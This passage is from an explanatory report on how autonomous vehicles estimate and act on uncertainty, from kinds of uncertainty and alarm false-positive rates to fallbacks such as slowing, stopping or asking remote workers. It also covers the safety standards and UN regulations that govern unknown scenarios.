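The networks in this comparison are old, but later results from Minderer and colleagues and from Taylor and colleagues support the same conclusion. Engineers can measure this decline only for changes they think of, such as by adding artificial snow to test images.

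### A property of the world or of the model?

Some of these difficulties may arise because the two kinds of uncertainty are not separate things in the world, though this has long been disputed. On one view, aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the system itself. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) describes it as variability that remains "even under perfect knowledge". Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, instead call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric otherwise.

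Suppose a model receives only people's positions and speeds, and 5% of those who stand at the kerb step out. More training on the same inputs won't help it predict which ones, so it has to treat the 5% as noise. A second model also receives the direction in which each person is looking. It learns that 21% of those looking at a gap in the traffic step out, compared with 1% of the rest. If a fifth of people are looking at a gap, the overall figure is still 5%, but the second model can learn part of what the first had to treat as noise, even though the street is the same.

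*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes the same effect, in which a richer model turns apparent noise into structure. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model. Even where the world is random, engineers have to learn how random it is. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so the paper treats the model of that randomness as epistemic.

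The two views are closer than they sound. For a given set of sensors and a given question the car has to answer, there is a lowest error rate that any software could achieve. The street and the sensors determine that rate, so the modeller can't choose it. But it changes if engineers add a radar, so a claim that uncertainty is aleatoric is incomplete unless it specifies what information the car has.

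A more damaging criticism is that researchers use the same word for different quantities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* lists several meanings of "aleatoric", including the randomness in the data, the uncertainty that would remain in a model's predictions after training on unlimited data, and the average entropy of current networks' predictions. A car can calculate only the last, which may be a poor estimate of the other two.

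Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove, but in Young's coin-flip example this definition conflicts with the usual measure. Young therefore proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from a different source would reduce. However, Young also shows that ensemble disagreement is an unreliable measure of either part.

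Engineers could avoid much of the dispute by checking whether the label changes anything. A report from the US research laboratory PNNL takes this approach to risk analysis, reassigning uncertainties from one category to the other to see whether the conclusions change. Developers could do the same with the uncertainty caused by a wet lens. If the car slows down under either label, the label doesn't matter for that decision. If the car asks for remote help under only one label, the developers need a better reason for choosing a label than the name of the formula that produced the number.

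### Does every estimate need its own estimate?

*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that estimates of epistemic uncertainty may themselves be uncertain. A car's uncertainty estimate may therefore seem to need an uncertainty estimate of its own, which would need another, and so on. Developers can add further layers, such as Bayesian models that place priors over priors, but Manchingal and colleagues say that these take a great deal of computation in complex or open-ended settings. The top layer always depends on values that somebody chose.

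A car that averages its models' predictions, at least, can handle layers of uncertainty without endless calculation. Suppose engineers give 80% of their confidence to one group of models, which estimates the chance of hitting a person at 0.1%, and 20% to another, which estimates it at 2%. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%. The car brakes because this is above the 0.2% threshold from the earlier example. Further layers could be averaged into a single probability in the same way.

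But the decision depends on the 80% the engineers gave the first group. If they had given it 96%, the overall chance would have been about 0.18% and the car would have driven on. They may have no data that favours 80% over 96%. Adding a layer therefore only moves the problem of an unsupported number to another part of the calculation.

A set of probabilities avoids choosing this number, because the software would keep both 0.1% and 2% without weighting them. Manchingal and colleagues support sets partly because Bayesian methods have to assign definite degrees of belief even when there is no knowledge to base them on. The limits of a set are also exact numbers, though, and someone could ask why the upper limit should be 2% and not 3%. The difference often doesn't matter for a car that guards against the worst probability in the set, since it would brake either way. The limit does matter if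 it is close to 0.2%, or if the true probability is outside the set. In that last case, a second set of limits from the same network might not help, because it could miss the true probability for the same reason.

The other reply is to test what the car does and worry less about its uncertainty estimate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as the loss a system expects from its best available action. Suppose braking has a loss of 1, hitting a person has a loss of 500, and p is the estimated chance of hitting someone without braking. The uncertainty is then 500p or 1, whichever is smaller. A car that puts p at 1% and a car that puts it at 50% are equally uncertain, because both will brake, with a loss of 1. Their entropies are 0.08 bits and 1 bit, but this difference doesn't affect the decision.

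This expected loss comes from the model's own beliefs, which may not match reality, as the paper acknowledges. Engineers therefore also need to observe what happens when the car acts. They can count collisions and unnecessary stops, while epistemic uncertainty has no true value they can measure. Hoel and colleagues did not need to know how much their networks should have disagreed to show that their simulated truck crashed less with its fallback.

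Testing the car's actions still leaves some doubt. If a car handles 1,000 unfamiliar scenes without a collision, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the chance of a collision per scene. This assumes that the next unfamiliar scene will come from the same source as the test scenes, which nobody can confirm for situations that nobody has thought of. The chain of checks therefore ends in a human judgment about whether the tests resemble the road, which is part of the engineers' assurance uncertainty.

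### Uses that survive the criticism

Some uses of an uncertainty estimate don't require its size to be right. An alarm is one, because a high estimate can be a good reason for caution even if the method misses most of what it should catch. Suppose a car would misread one scene in 1,000, and its alarm sounds in 1% of the scenes it reads correctly. The result depends on how many of the misread scenes set it off:

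| Share of misread scenes that trigger the alarm | Chance of a misreading if it sounds | Chance if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.5% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.09% |

If the car has no alarm, the chance of a misreading is 0.1%. When even the poor alarm sounds, a misreading is ten times as likely, so slowing down may be worthwhile. The chance is barely lower than 0.1% when that alarm is silent. Engineers can't know which row of the table applies to kinds of scene they have never tested, so they can more easily justify extra caution when the uncertainty estimate is high than reduced caution when it is low.

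An imperfect uncertainty estimate is still useful for choosing which scenes people should label, because the choice needs only a rough ranking and engineers can check whether the new labels reduce errors. But ranking scenes by how much the networks disagree will miss those that all the networks misread in the same way. A company should therefore spend part of its labelling budget on randomly chosen scenes, where people may notice these shared mistakes.

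Developers can still use a calibrated probability of a specific, observable event, such as a pedestrian stepping out within two seconds, as long as they keep checking it against what happens. The evidence is much weaker for treating an epistemic estimate as the car's probability of failure in a new city. It is also too weak to justify removing a fixed precaution, such as braking for unidentified obstacles, solely because the networks all classify the road as clear.

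## What should a vehicle do when it is uncertain?

Extra caution can mean anything from easing off the accelerator to stopping in the road, and researchers working on uncertainty estimates have often not said which the vehicle should do. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), Aravantinos and Schlicht examined the reasons researchers gave for this work. They found a clear "gut feeling" that the estimates would help safety, but very little explanation of how.

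Their proposal comes from the way carmakers handle failing hardware. When engineers can't make a failure rare enough before a car goes on sale, they add a mechanism that catches it on the road. They list the faults that could cause harm, find a way to detect each one, and decide how the car will react. An uncertainty estimate would mainly help detect faults, though it could also help the car choose which component to trust when two contradict each other. The car's designers would still have to plan the reaction as a whole. Aravantinos and Schlicht stress that only a complete system can be safe or unsafe, so nobody can make a neural network safe by itself.

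### Doubt as a fault detector

The list of faults has to be more specific than "false positive" and "false negative". For a network that draws boxes around objects, Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest faults such as a missed pedestrian, a missed bicycle, a pedestrian mistaken for a car, and a heading error of less than 5° or less than 10°. Engineers may tolerate some of these much more than others.

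These entries describe failures without giving their causes. This is useful when nobody can list every scene a car might meet, because "missed pedestrian" covers someone in yellow clothing, in smoke or in a costume no developer has imagined.

Aravantinos and Schlicht also argue that a continuous uncertainty score is not in itself relevant to safety. A fault, such as a missed pedestrian, is either present or absent. The score only helps to decide which, so engineers have to choose a threshold above which the car treats the fault as present.

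This avoids having to check an uncertainty estimate against a true value, which does not exist. If two networks both detect a pedestrian but give different uncertainties, nobody can say which number is better. But engineers can count how many of each network's errors come with an uncertainty score above the threshold. Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in a car's electronics, call the share of faults that a mechanism detects its diagnostic coverage. If a network misses 200 pedestrians in a test and the alarm sounds for 150 of them, the alarm's coverage of that fault is 75%.

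Showing that an alarm has high coverage can take a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of errors, engineers need to see it catch 59 in a row, because an alarm that catches exactly 95% would do so just under 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). If the car makes one error every 1,000 hours, collecting 59 real cases takes about 59,000 hours of driving. Engineers can produce errors faster by degrading images or using a simulator, but the measured coverage then applies only to errors with those causes. An alarm that goes off when the car misses a pedestrian in artificial fog may not go off when the car misses one because of a costume.

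Aravantinos and Schlicht discuss a weakness in the hardware analogy. Detectors of this kind usually guard against random failures, such as a faulty chip. Ordinary software gives the same output for the same input, so engineers who find a fault are supposed to fix it, not estimate how often it will recur. They reply that networks are unpredictable in practice. If a pedestrian moves slightly within an image, the network may give a different answer, and nobody knows in advance which small changes matter. This seems a good reason to monitor networks on the road. The analogy is still imperfect, though, because cars that run the same network share its mistakes, while chips in different cars mostly fail independently.

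The car may also need more than a yes-or-no alarm, even for a yes-or-no fault. In the earlier braking example, the car braked if the chance of hitting someone was above 0.2%. A less disruptive reaction, such as slowing slightly, would have a lower threshold, so an alarm with a single threshold can't serve both.

*Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues, 2021) adds a third answer, "cannot be verified", and assigns it a separate action. In the paper's example, one vehicle follows another closely by coordinating with it. If the follower can't verify that its distance is safe or that it has read the speed limit correctly, it switches to ordinary adaptive cruise control. The software estimates its uncertainty about a speed sign using dropout and a learned measure of noise, then converts the total into a probability that it has read the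 sign correctly. It combines that probability with speeds and distances to calculate the probability of each of six states, such as "safe" or "too fast and much too close".

The software then acts on the most probable state, and in a near-tie its designers can have it choose the more dangerous one. This rule seems too weak. If "safe" had a probability of 60% and "too fast and much too close" had 40%, the follower would keep driving, even though a much smaller chance of a collision would justify braking. The researchers made up all the inputs except the sign readings, so their tests show that the mechanism works but not that it makes driving safer.

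### How often the alarm would be wrong

An alarm can catch most dangerous errors and still be false almost every time it sounds. Suppose the software makes 10 decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them. That is 36 false alarms an hour. Suppose also that the car dangerously misreads a scene once in 1,000 hours, and that the alarm catches 95% of these cases. Over 1,000 hours, the car will have 36,000 false alarms and an average of 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 38,000 is real.

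The obvious remedy is to wait and see whether the alarm persists. The car might react only if the score stays above the threshold for three frames in a row. How much this helps depends on whether false alarms come singly or in runs. In every row of this table, 0.1% of frames produce a false alarm, and an unbroken run counts as one alarm:

| Pattern of false alarms | False alarms if one frame is enough | False alarms if the car waits for three | Real alarms if the car waits for three |
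|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 36 an hour | 1 in 28,000 hours | 96% |
| Half continue into the next frame | 18 an hour | 4.5 an hour | 1 in 4,700 |
| Each lasts two seconds | 1.8 an hour | 1.8 an hour | 1 in 1,900 |

The last row is probably closer to real driving than the first, where filtering looks like a complete solution. A plastic bag that confuses the network in one frame will usually confuse it in the next. In that case, waiting for three frames removes no false alarms, and the improvement on one in 38,000 comes only from counting each run once.

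Waiting also reduces the distance left for braking. Two extra frames take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels nearly 3 metres. The table assumes that real misreadings last long enough to pass the filter, but a person who steps out suddenly may not give the car that much time. Uber's one-second delay at Tempe was a filter of this kind, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it.

Whether a car should react to alarms when only one in 1,900 is real depends on the reaction. The braking example assigned a penalty of 1 to braking and 500 to hitting a person. If every real alarm would otherwise end in hitting someone, and the reaction always prevents it, then reacting to an alarm avoids an average penalty of 500/1,900, or about 0.26. That is too little to justify braking, but it justifies slowing slightly if slowing has a penalty of 0.1 and is enough to prevent the collision. If only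 one alarm in 38,000 is real, the average penalty avoided is 0.013, which is too little to justify even slowing slightly. A car can therefore react mildly to a poor alarm, but needs much better evidence for a severe reaction.

### Slowing down and leaving more room

Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF Entropy*, designed a mild reaction to suit a particular fault. Their example is a street sweeper in a striped uniform, whom the software may mistake for a traffic cone when he bends down. A car can safely pass close to a cone, but it could hit a sweeper who steps sideways.

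Five detectors process each frame, and the software calculates an entropy from their average answer for each object. It then adds 10% of that entropy for every detector that failed to find the object. An object with an entropy of 1.3 that only two of the five detect therefore ends up with 1.69. The planner discourages the car from entering a zone around each object, and the size of the zone depends on the result:

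| Final entropy | Approximate zone around the object |
|---|---|
| Low (below 1.2) | Depends on the label: 8 by 0.5 metres for a cone, 15 by 1.5 metres for a person |
| Medium (1.2 to 1.6) | 15 by 1.5 metres, whatever the label |
| High (above 1.6) | 23 by 2.5 metres |

In one test, the detectors at first labelled the sweeper a cone, with high entropy. A planner that received only the label drove straight past him, while the new planner steered around him. When the detectors labelled him a person with low entropy, the two planners drove similarly. The car does not need to identify the object to act cautiously, because the cautious action is the same for a cone or a person.

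Peng and colleagues tested the software only on filmed scenes, feeding the results to a simulated car travelling at 34 mph. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult images, the software identified risky detections with 90.0% accuracy and had a false alarm rate of 10.8%. Those figures don't measure how often it would react on an ordinary street, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge determines whether the car is too cautious. Leaving extra room may also push the car into the next lane if the zone extends 2.5 metres and the lane is 3.5 metres wide. And if none of the five detectors finds the sweeper, the car won't leave room for it.

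Slowing down helps with a wider range of faults because it gives the software more time, whatever the cause of its uncertainty. The racing car with speed tiers did this. But slowing down is not always safe. The Waymo car in San Antonio should not have entered the floodwater at any speed, and it was swept away even though it had slowed down.

Sudden braking can itself cause injuries. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports that unexpected hard braking contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Zoox said that its software might have "reacted over-cautiously" or wrongly anticipated a collision. In the notice for the resulting recall of 258 vehicles, NHTSA (2025) says that a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind, for example, could trigger the braking.

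People inside the cars have also been injured. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, companies reported at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. The figures come from federal workplace records that TechCrunch obtained. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a driver in Phoenix who was unable to work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason.

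These records are incomplete, and they don't show whether the software was uncertain. Calculating an injury rate from the 24 injuries would also require the number of miles the test cars drove. Engadget reports that the cars often braked for debris that wasn't there. A car may do this because it is confident that the debris exists, and a good uncertainty estimate could then prevent some of the braking. But making cars brake hard when they are uncertain could cause more of these injuries.

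Other road users also have to interpret the car's behaviour without seeing the reason for it. If a car slows because it is uncertain about a shadow, a pedestrian may think it is letting them cross. If the car then resolves the uncertainty and speeds up, the pedestrian is in more danger than if it had never slowed. The lorry driver who reversed into a driverless shuttle had also misjudged what it would do.

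Developers could make hesitation easier to understand by having the car slow gradually and stay slow for a while. One way is to use two thresholds, so that the car becomes cautious when its uncertainty rises above, say, 1.6 but returns to normal only when it falls below 1.2. This would stop the car from repeatedly slowing and speeding up as the estimate fluctuates, but it would also make each false alarm last longer.

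### Stopping

If the uncertainty is serious and persists, the vehicle can move to a minimal risk condition. A truck on a freeway might pull off the road, and a robotaxi might pull over to the kerb or stop in its lane.

These manoeuvres require different amounts of knowledge. To stop in its lane, a car needs little more than working brakes, but it may then block the traffic behind it. To pull over, it has to find a clear space and track everyone near its path, using the same perception system whose uncertainty prompted the manoeuvre. The Cruise car misjudged the collision, then dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Engineers therefore need to decide which manoeuvre suits each fault, because software cannot always fall back on the same one.

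A stopped car can also block a street, and a fleet of stopped cars can block many streets at once. Engadget reports that robotaxis have held up traffic in cities including San Antonio, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Atlanta, and names power cuts as one cause. A car that stopped for every false alarm in the last row of the table would stop nearly twice an hour.

### Asking a person for help

Most robotaxi companies avoid some of these stops by letting the car request advice from a remote worker. The frequency of these requests would be good evidence of how often the cars reach their limits, but the companies keep it secret. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for this figure, and all seven refused to provide it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

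Markey had asked for the number of sessions per mile or trip, and for the share of sessions in which the worker's input changed the car's plan. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility replied that its rate was changing continually and that comparisons between companies could mislead. The concern about comparisons is partly fair, because a company whose cars ask for help early and often may be safer than one whose cars rarely ask. But the second figure Markey requested would help distinguish the two by showing how often the help made a difference.

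Aurora says its trucks request help in certain situations that would benefit from human judgment, such as an unusual road closure. May Mobility says its remote workers can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes that falls outside its pre-approved behaviour. A vehicle could recognise either situation with a fixed rule, so these accounts are not evidence that the companies use estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

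The number of remote workers roughly limits how often cars can ask for help. In *Advice, not control* (February 2026), Waymo said that it had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If the whole fleet were driving and each request took 30 seconds, the workers could answer at most 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car. If every car sent 36 false alarms an hour, the workers would have just over two seconds for each. A car therefore can't ask for help every time it is uncertain. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that Waymo's software resolves most of its requests before a person responds, which suggests that the cars ask early and that they often don't need the answer.

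The arrangement is weakest when many cars need help at the same time. If a power cut made all 3,000 cars request help at once, each worker would have about 43 requests, and the last cars would wait more than 20 minutes.

Markey's office was also concerned about delays in the connection. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, and their signals take 250 milliseconds to travel one way, compared with 150 from its US centres. May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. A car at 30 mph travels about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters if someone is steering it remotely. Tesla allows remote steering at up to 10 mph. When a worker is advising a car that is waiting or moving slowly, the larger delay is probably the time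 the worker needs to notice the request and understand the scene, which the transmission figures don't include.

Aurora says that if nobody answers a request for help, its truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can do so without the guidance it has just requested.

The remote worker can also be wrong. Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo car in Austin acted on a worker's wrong answer and passed a school bus. A car can reject advice that conflicts with something it has clearly detected, such as an instruction to drive through a visible barrier. But it has little basis for rejecting an answer when, as in Austin, it requested help because it could not settle the question itself.

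A car with a driver on board can hand over control instead. This costs the company almost nothing, but the driver may not be ready. At Tempe, the operator looked up only a second before the impact, and at Williston the driver kept silencing warnings by touching the wheel. A car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to look up, understand the scene and take over. Warnings that early are hard to get. In milder bad weather, the ensemble of five that Grewal and colleagues tested was less reliable three seconds ahead than one second ahead.

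Frequent false alarms would make matters worse, because a driver who gets 36 pointless requests an hour will soon learn to ignore them. Handing over control is better suited to limits the car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway. When the car suddenly becomes uncertain, it needs another response it can carry out alone while the driver gets ready.

### Proving safety within an error band

Engineers can also work out in advance how much perception error a car can tolerate and design its controls around that figure. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and his colleagues do this with what they call a perception contract. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares it to driving with a speedometer that may be wrong by up to 5 mph. A driver who keeps the reading at least 5 mph below the limit will never speed,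 even without knowing the true speed.

Mitra's group starts by assuming that the controls are safe when perception is perfect. They then find a range that contains the perception system's error and prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the error remains within that range. They have done this for keeping a car in its lane and for landing aircraft.

Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide drives in a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.8 metres on each side when it is centred. Suppose also that its perception network misjudges its position by at most 0.3 metres, and its controls keep the measured position within 0.5 metres of the centre. The true position is then never more than 0.8 metres off, so the car stays in its lane even if nobody understands how the network works.

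If the error grows to 0.6 metres, the proof no longer applies. The car could be 1.1 metres off centre, with one side 0.3 metres over the line, while its measured position is still within 0.5 metres of centre, so the controls would not react. The car may still be safe, for instance if the next lane is empty, but the contract doesn't guarantee it.

For a neural network, the group can give a statistical guarantee of how often the error stays within the band. If that is 99.9% of frames, then at 10 frames a second the error falls outside the band in 36 frames an hour. A single bad frame would hardly matter, because a car moves very little sideways in a tenth of a second, but 20 in a row could take it out of its lane. As with false alarms, the average rate is therefore less informative than how the bad frames cluster.

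Engineers could choose a wider band, but the car would have less freedom to move. With an error of up to 0.8 metres, the controls in this example would have to keep the measured position exactly on the centre line. The width of the band also depends on conditions such as fog and glare, so a car that relies on a contract needs a way to detect when conditions are worse than the contract assumes. An uncertainty estimate could provide this warning, but it would still raise false alarms and miss some faults.

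A band is easiest to define for something continuous, such as a position in a lane. It is harder to define a small error when a network fails to detect a pedestrian. Boeing and Mitra have a similar problem in aviation, because Boeing wants guarantees both that the aircraft has lined up with the runway and that the runway is free of obstacles. The results Boeing reported to Quanta were for alignment, which had improved in simulation.

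## What do safety standards and regulations ask about unknown scenarios?

Error bands and alarms are design choices, and a developer can leave them out unless a standard or a law requires something of the kind. A rule could oblige the car to estimate its own uncertainty while it drives. It could also oblige the developer to estimate the residual risk (the risk that remains after all the safety work) from scenarios that nobody has identified. None of the main texts requires a car to calculate its epistemic uncertainty, although several expect it to recognise some of its limits. More of them require something from the developer:

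| Text | Legal force | Must the car estimate its own uncertainty? | Must the developer estimate risk from unknown scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, on malfunctions | Voluntary | No | No |
| ISO 21448, on hazards without a malfunction | Voluntary | No | Yes, under clause 11 |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Voluntary | No, but it may choose this as a safeguard | In part, for errors by AI components |
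| UL 4600, on safety cases | Voluntary | No | It must argue that the risk is acceptable |
| ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving as a whole | Voluntary | No | Yes, by way of ISO 21448 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding on countries that apply it, probably from January 2027 | No | Not separately |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | No | It must assess residual risk overall |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Binding, but not yet fully in effect | No | No |
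| US federal rules | No performance rule for automated driving yet | No | No |

Companies can choose whether to follow a voluntary standard, but a carmaker's contracts may require its suppliers to follow one, and a court may ask why a company ignored it.

### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics and software, such as a failed chip or code that departs from its specification. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well a driver could control it. For hazards with the highest rating, the standard suggests a limit of one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Engineers can work towards this limit because chips of the same type fail at similar rates in every car, and manufacturers can test thousands of them.

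A neural network may label a motorised tricycle as a car without any fault in its chips or code, because its training led to that output. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality is safe and deals with departures from it. Engineers could therefore follow ISO 26262 perfectly and still produce a dangerous car if the intended functionality is itself inadequate.

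ISO 21448 covers these inadequacies, which it calls functional insufficiencies. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from them. Some insufficiencies are gaps in the specification. ISO gives the example of a system that can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody specified that sign. Uber's failure to allow for people crossing between junctions was another such gap. Other insufficiencies are performance limits, such as a sensor with too short a range. The tricycle could belong to either group, depending on whether the specification mentions tricycles.

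The boundary with ISO 26262 is not perfectly sharp. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault, meaning one built into the design. But it provides separate measures for the two, which seems right because a reviewer could check every line of a network's code without discovering that the network misidentifies tricycles.

ISO 21448 applies to automation from Level 1 to Level 5. It covers reasonably foreseeable driver inattention at Level 2 and hazards from remote assistance, which would include the remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

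### Shrinking the unknown

Clause 4.2.2 of ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers don't have to empty Areas 2 and 3, but they have to show that the risk remaining in them is acceptable.

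If a company's robotaxi would drive into deep water and nobody at the company has thought about floods, then floods are in Area 3. Clause 7 requires engineers to look for triggering conditions, the features of a scenario that set off an insufficiency. If someone thinks of standing water, floods move to Area 2. Under Clause 8, engineers can then modify the system, restrict where it operates, hand control to a person, or act against foreseeable misuse. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted where its cars operated as an interim remedy.

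Clause 10 of ISO 21448 covers tests of known scenarios. Engineers test sensing, planning and actuation, then the whole system, and evaluate the remaining risk. If a fix for driving in floods works, flood scenarios are reclassified into Area 1, the category for known scenarios that are not hazardous.

Clause 11 covers scenarios that engineers did not anticipate, which would include floods if nobody had thought of them. Engineers look for unknown hazards with methods such as long drives on public roads and randomised simulations. The clause requires validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk from them. Clause 12 covers the decision to release the system, and Clause 13, which was not in the 2019 version, covers what happens after release. If a customer's car is the first to encounter a flood, engineers should evaluate the problem and resolve it.

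"Known" here means known to the developer, not to the car, so the four areas organise assurance uncertainty. A car can be very uncertain in an Area 1 scenario and confident in an Area 3 scenario.

A software update can also make a familiar scenario hazardous. The release that led some Waymo cars to pass school buses did this, and at first nobody at the company knew. After each update, a developer therefore has to decide how much of its clause 11 evidence still applies.

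### Putting a number on residual risk

The evaluation under clause 11 uses two terms from clause 3. An acceptance criterion (3.1) is the level of risk the developer considers reasonable, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres. A validation target (3.33) is a test result that would be evidence that the system meets the criterion, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

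Suppose a developer decides that false emergency braking may injure at most one person in 10 million hours of driving. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take 30 million hours without an injury. Engineers can shorten the test by counting false braking instead of injuries:

acceptable rate of false braking = acceptable rate of injury / (P₁ × P₂ × P₃)

P₁ is the chance that another vehicle is close behind when the car brakes, P₂ the chance that the driver behind then fails to avoid a collision, and P₃ the chance that the collision injures someone. If each is 10%, their product is 0.001, and the car is allowed to brake falsely once in 10,000 hours. The test now requires 30,000 hours of driving without false braking, which a modest test fleet can manage.

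This method is weak because engineers estimate the three probabilities from situations they already know. Suppose an unknown scenario makes the car brake falsely, mainly in dense traffic, and another vehicle is close behind in 80% of those cases. A car that only just met the target would then injure people eight times as often as the developer had accepted, and the test could have revealed this only if it included enough dense traffic.

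A developer can also avoid such calculations, because ISO allows qualitative acceptance criteria, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. ISO's definition of unreasonable risk depends on "valid societal moral concepts" and contains no number. Two companies could comply with clause 11 while holding themselves to very different levels of safety.

ISO 21448 also leaves room for a car to estimate its own uncertainty. It describes a car's perceived scene as an incomplete, uncertain and possibly wrong projection of the real one. Its definition of fallback (3.5) includes the response to a functional insufficiency that the system or driver has detected, such as a sensor blocked by ice, though ice is much easier to detect than an object the network has never learned about. The bibliography lists Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper on uncertainty in computer vision, but that creates no obligation,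 and no clause is devoted to runtime uncertainty.

### AI components, safety cases and whole systems

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO 21448 also began as a PAS in 2019.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its training and test data, and argue from evidence that its remaining errors don't create an unreasonable risk. They should therefore be able to explain why a data set without tricycles is adequate for the streets where the car will drive. The specification also covers measures during operation, including monitoring and the use of field data. These could include an ensemble or a check on distance from the training data, but the developer decides whether to use either. A developer that relies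 on such an alarm would also need evidence of how well it works, such as the share of dangerous errors it catches.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, is a standard for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600 lists many topics that a developer has to address, including perception, machine learning and what the car does when it leaves its operational design domain. An independent assessor then checks the safety case. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for driving or prescribe a technology.

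Its main tool for field data is the safety performance indicator, a metric tied to a claim in the safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its cars miss fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. If field data show that they miss one in 2,000, the claim is false, and the developer has to change the car or the argument. Engineers can notice the higher rate without having predicted its cause, so an indicator can reveal harm from unknown scenarios. The cars need a way to identify pedestrians they missed, for example by checking recordings for pedestrians who first appear at very close range.

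ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, applies to complete Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It combines functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity, and covers design, testing and monitoring after release. It largely relies on ISO 21448 for unknown scenarios. Its main addition is to make developers consider the different causes of harm together, because a blocked sensor and an unfamiliar object may require the same fallback.

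### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved rules that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum voted twice on the same rules because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty, whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, China and Canada. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN Regulation is binding once a country applies it, while a Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country may adopt through its own process.

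Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect it to take effect in January 2027.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) explains that the central requirement is for the system to be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must operate a safety management system and produce a safety case. It must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, then monitor it after release. Session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the regulation-tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, describe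 the rules as relying more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests.

Regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers "reasonably foreseeable conditions", according to Inside Global Tech. A separate UN text on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, describes an automated driving system as able to manage all situations "reasonably expected" within its operational design domain. These phrases could exclude the scenarios that matter most here. A flood is foreseeable, but a collision like the one that threw a pedestrian into the Cruise car's path is harder to classify.

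The comparison with a human driver partly fills this gap, because it applies to scenes nobody listed. A competent driver who saw a collision in the next lane would probably slow down without having planned for it. But regulators can make this comparison only for scenes that they test or that have already happened. The draft guidance also leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do.

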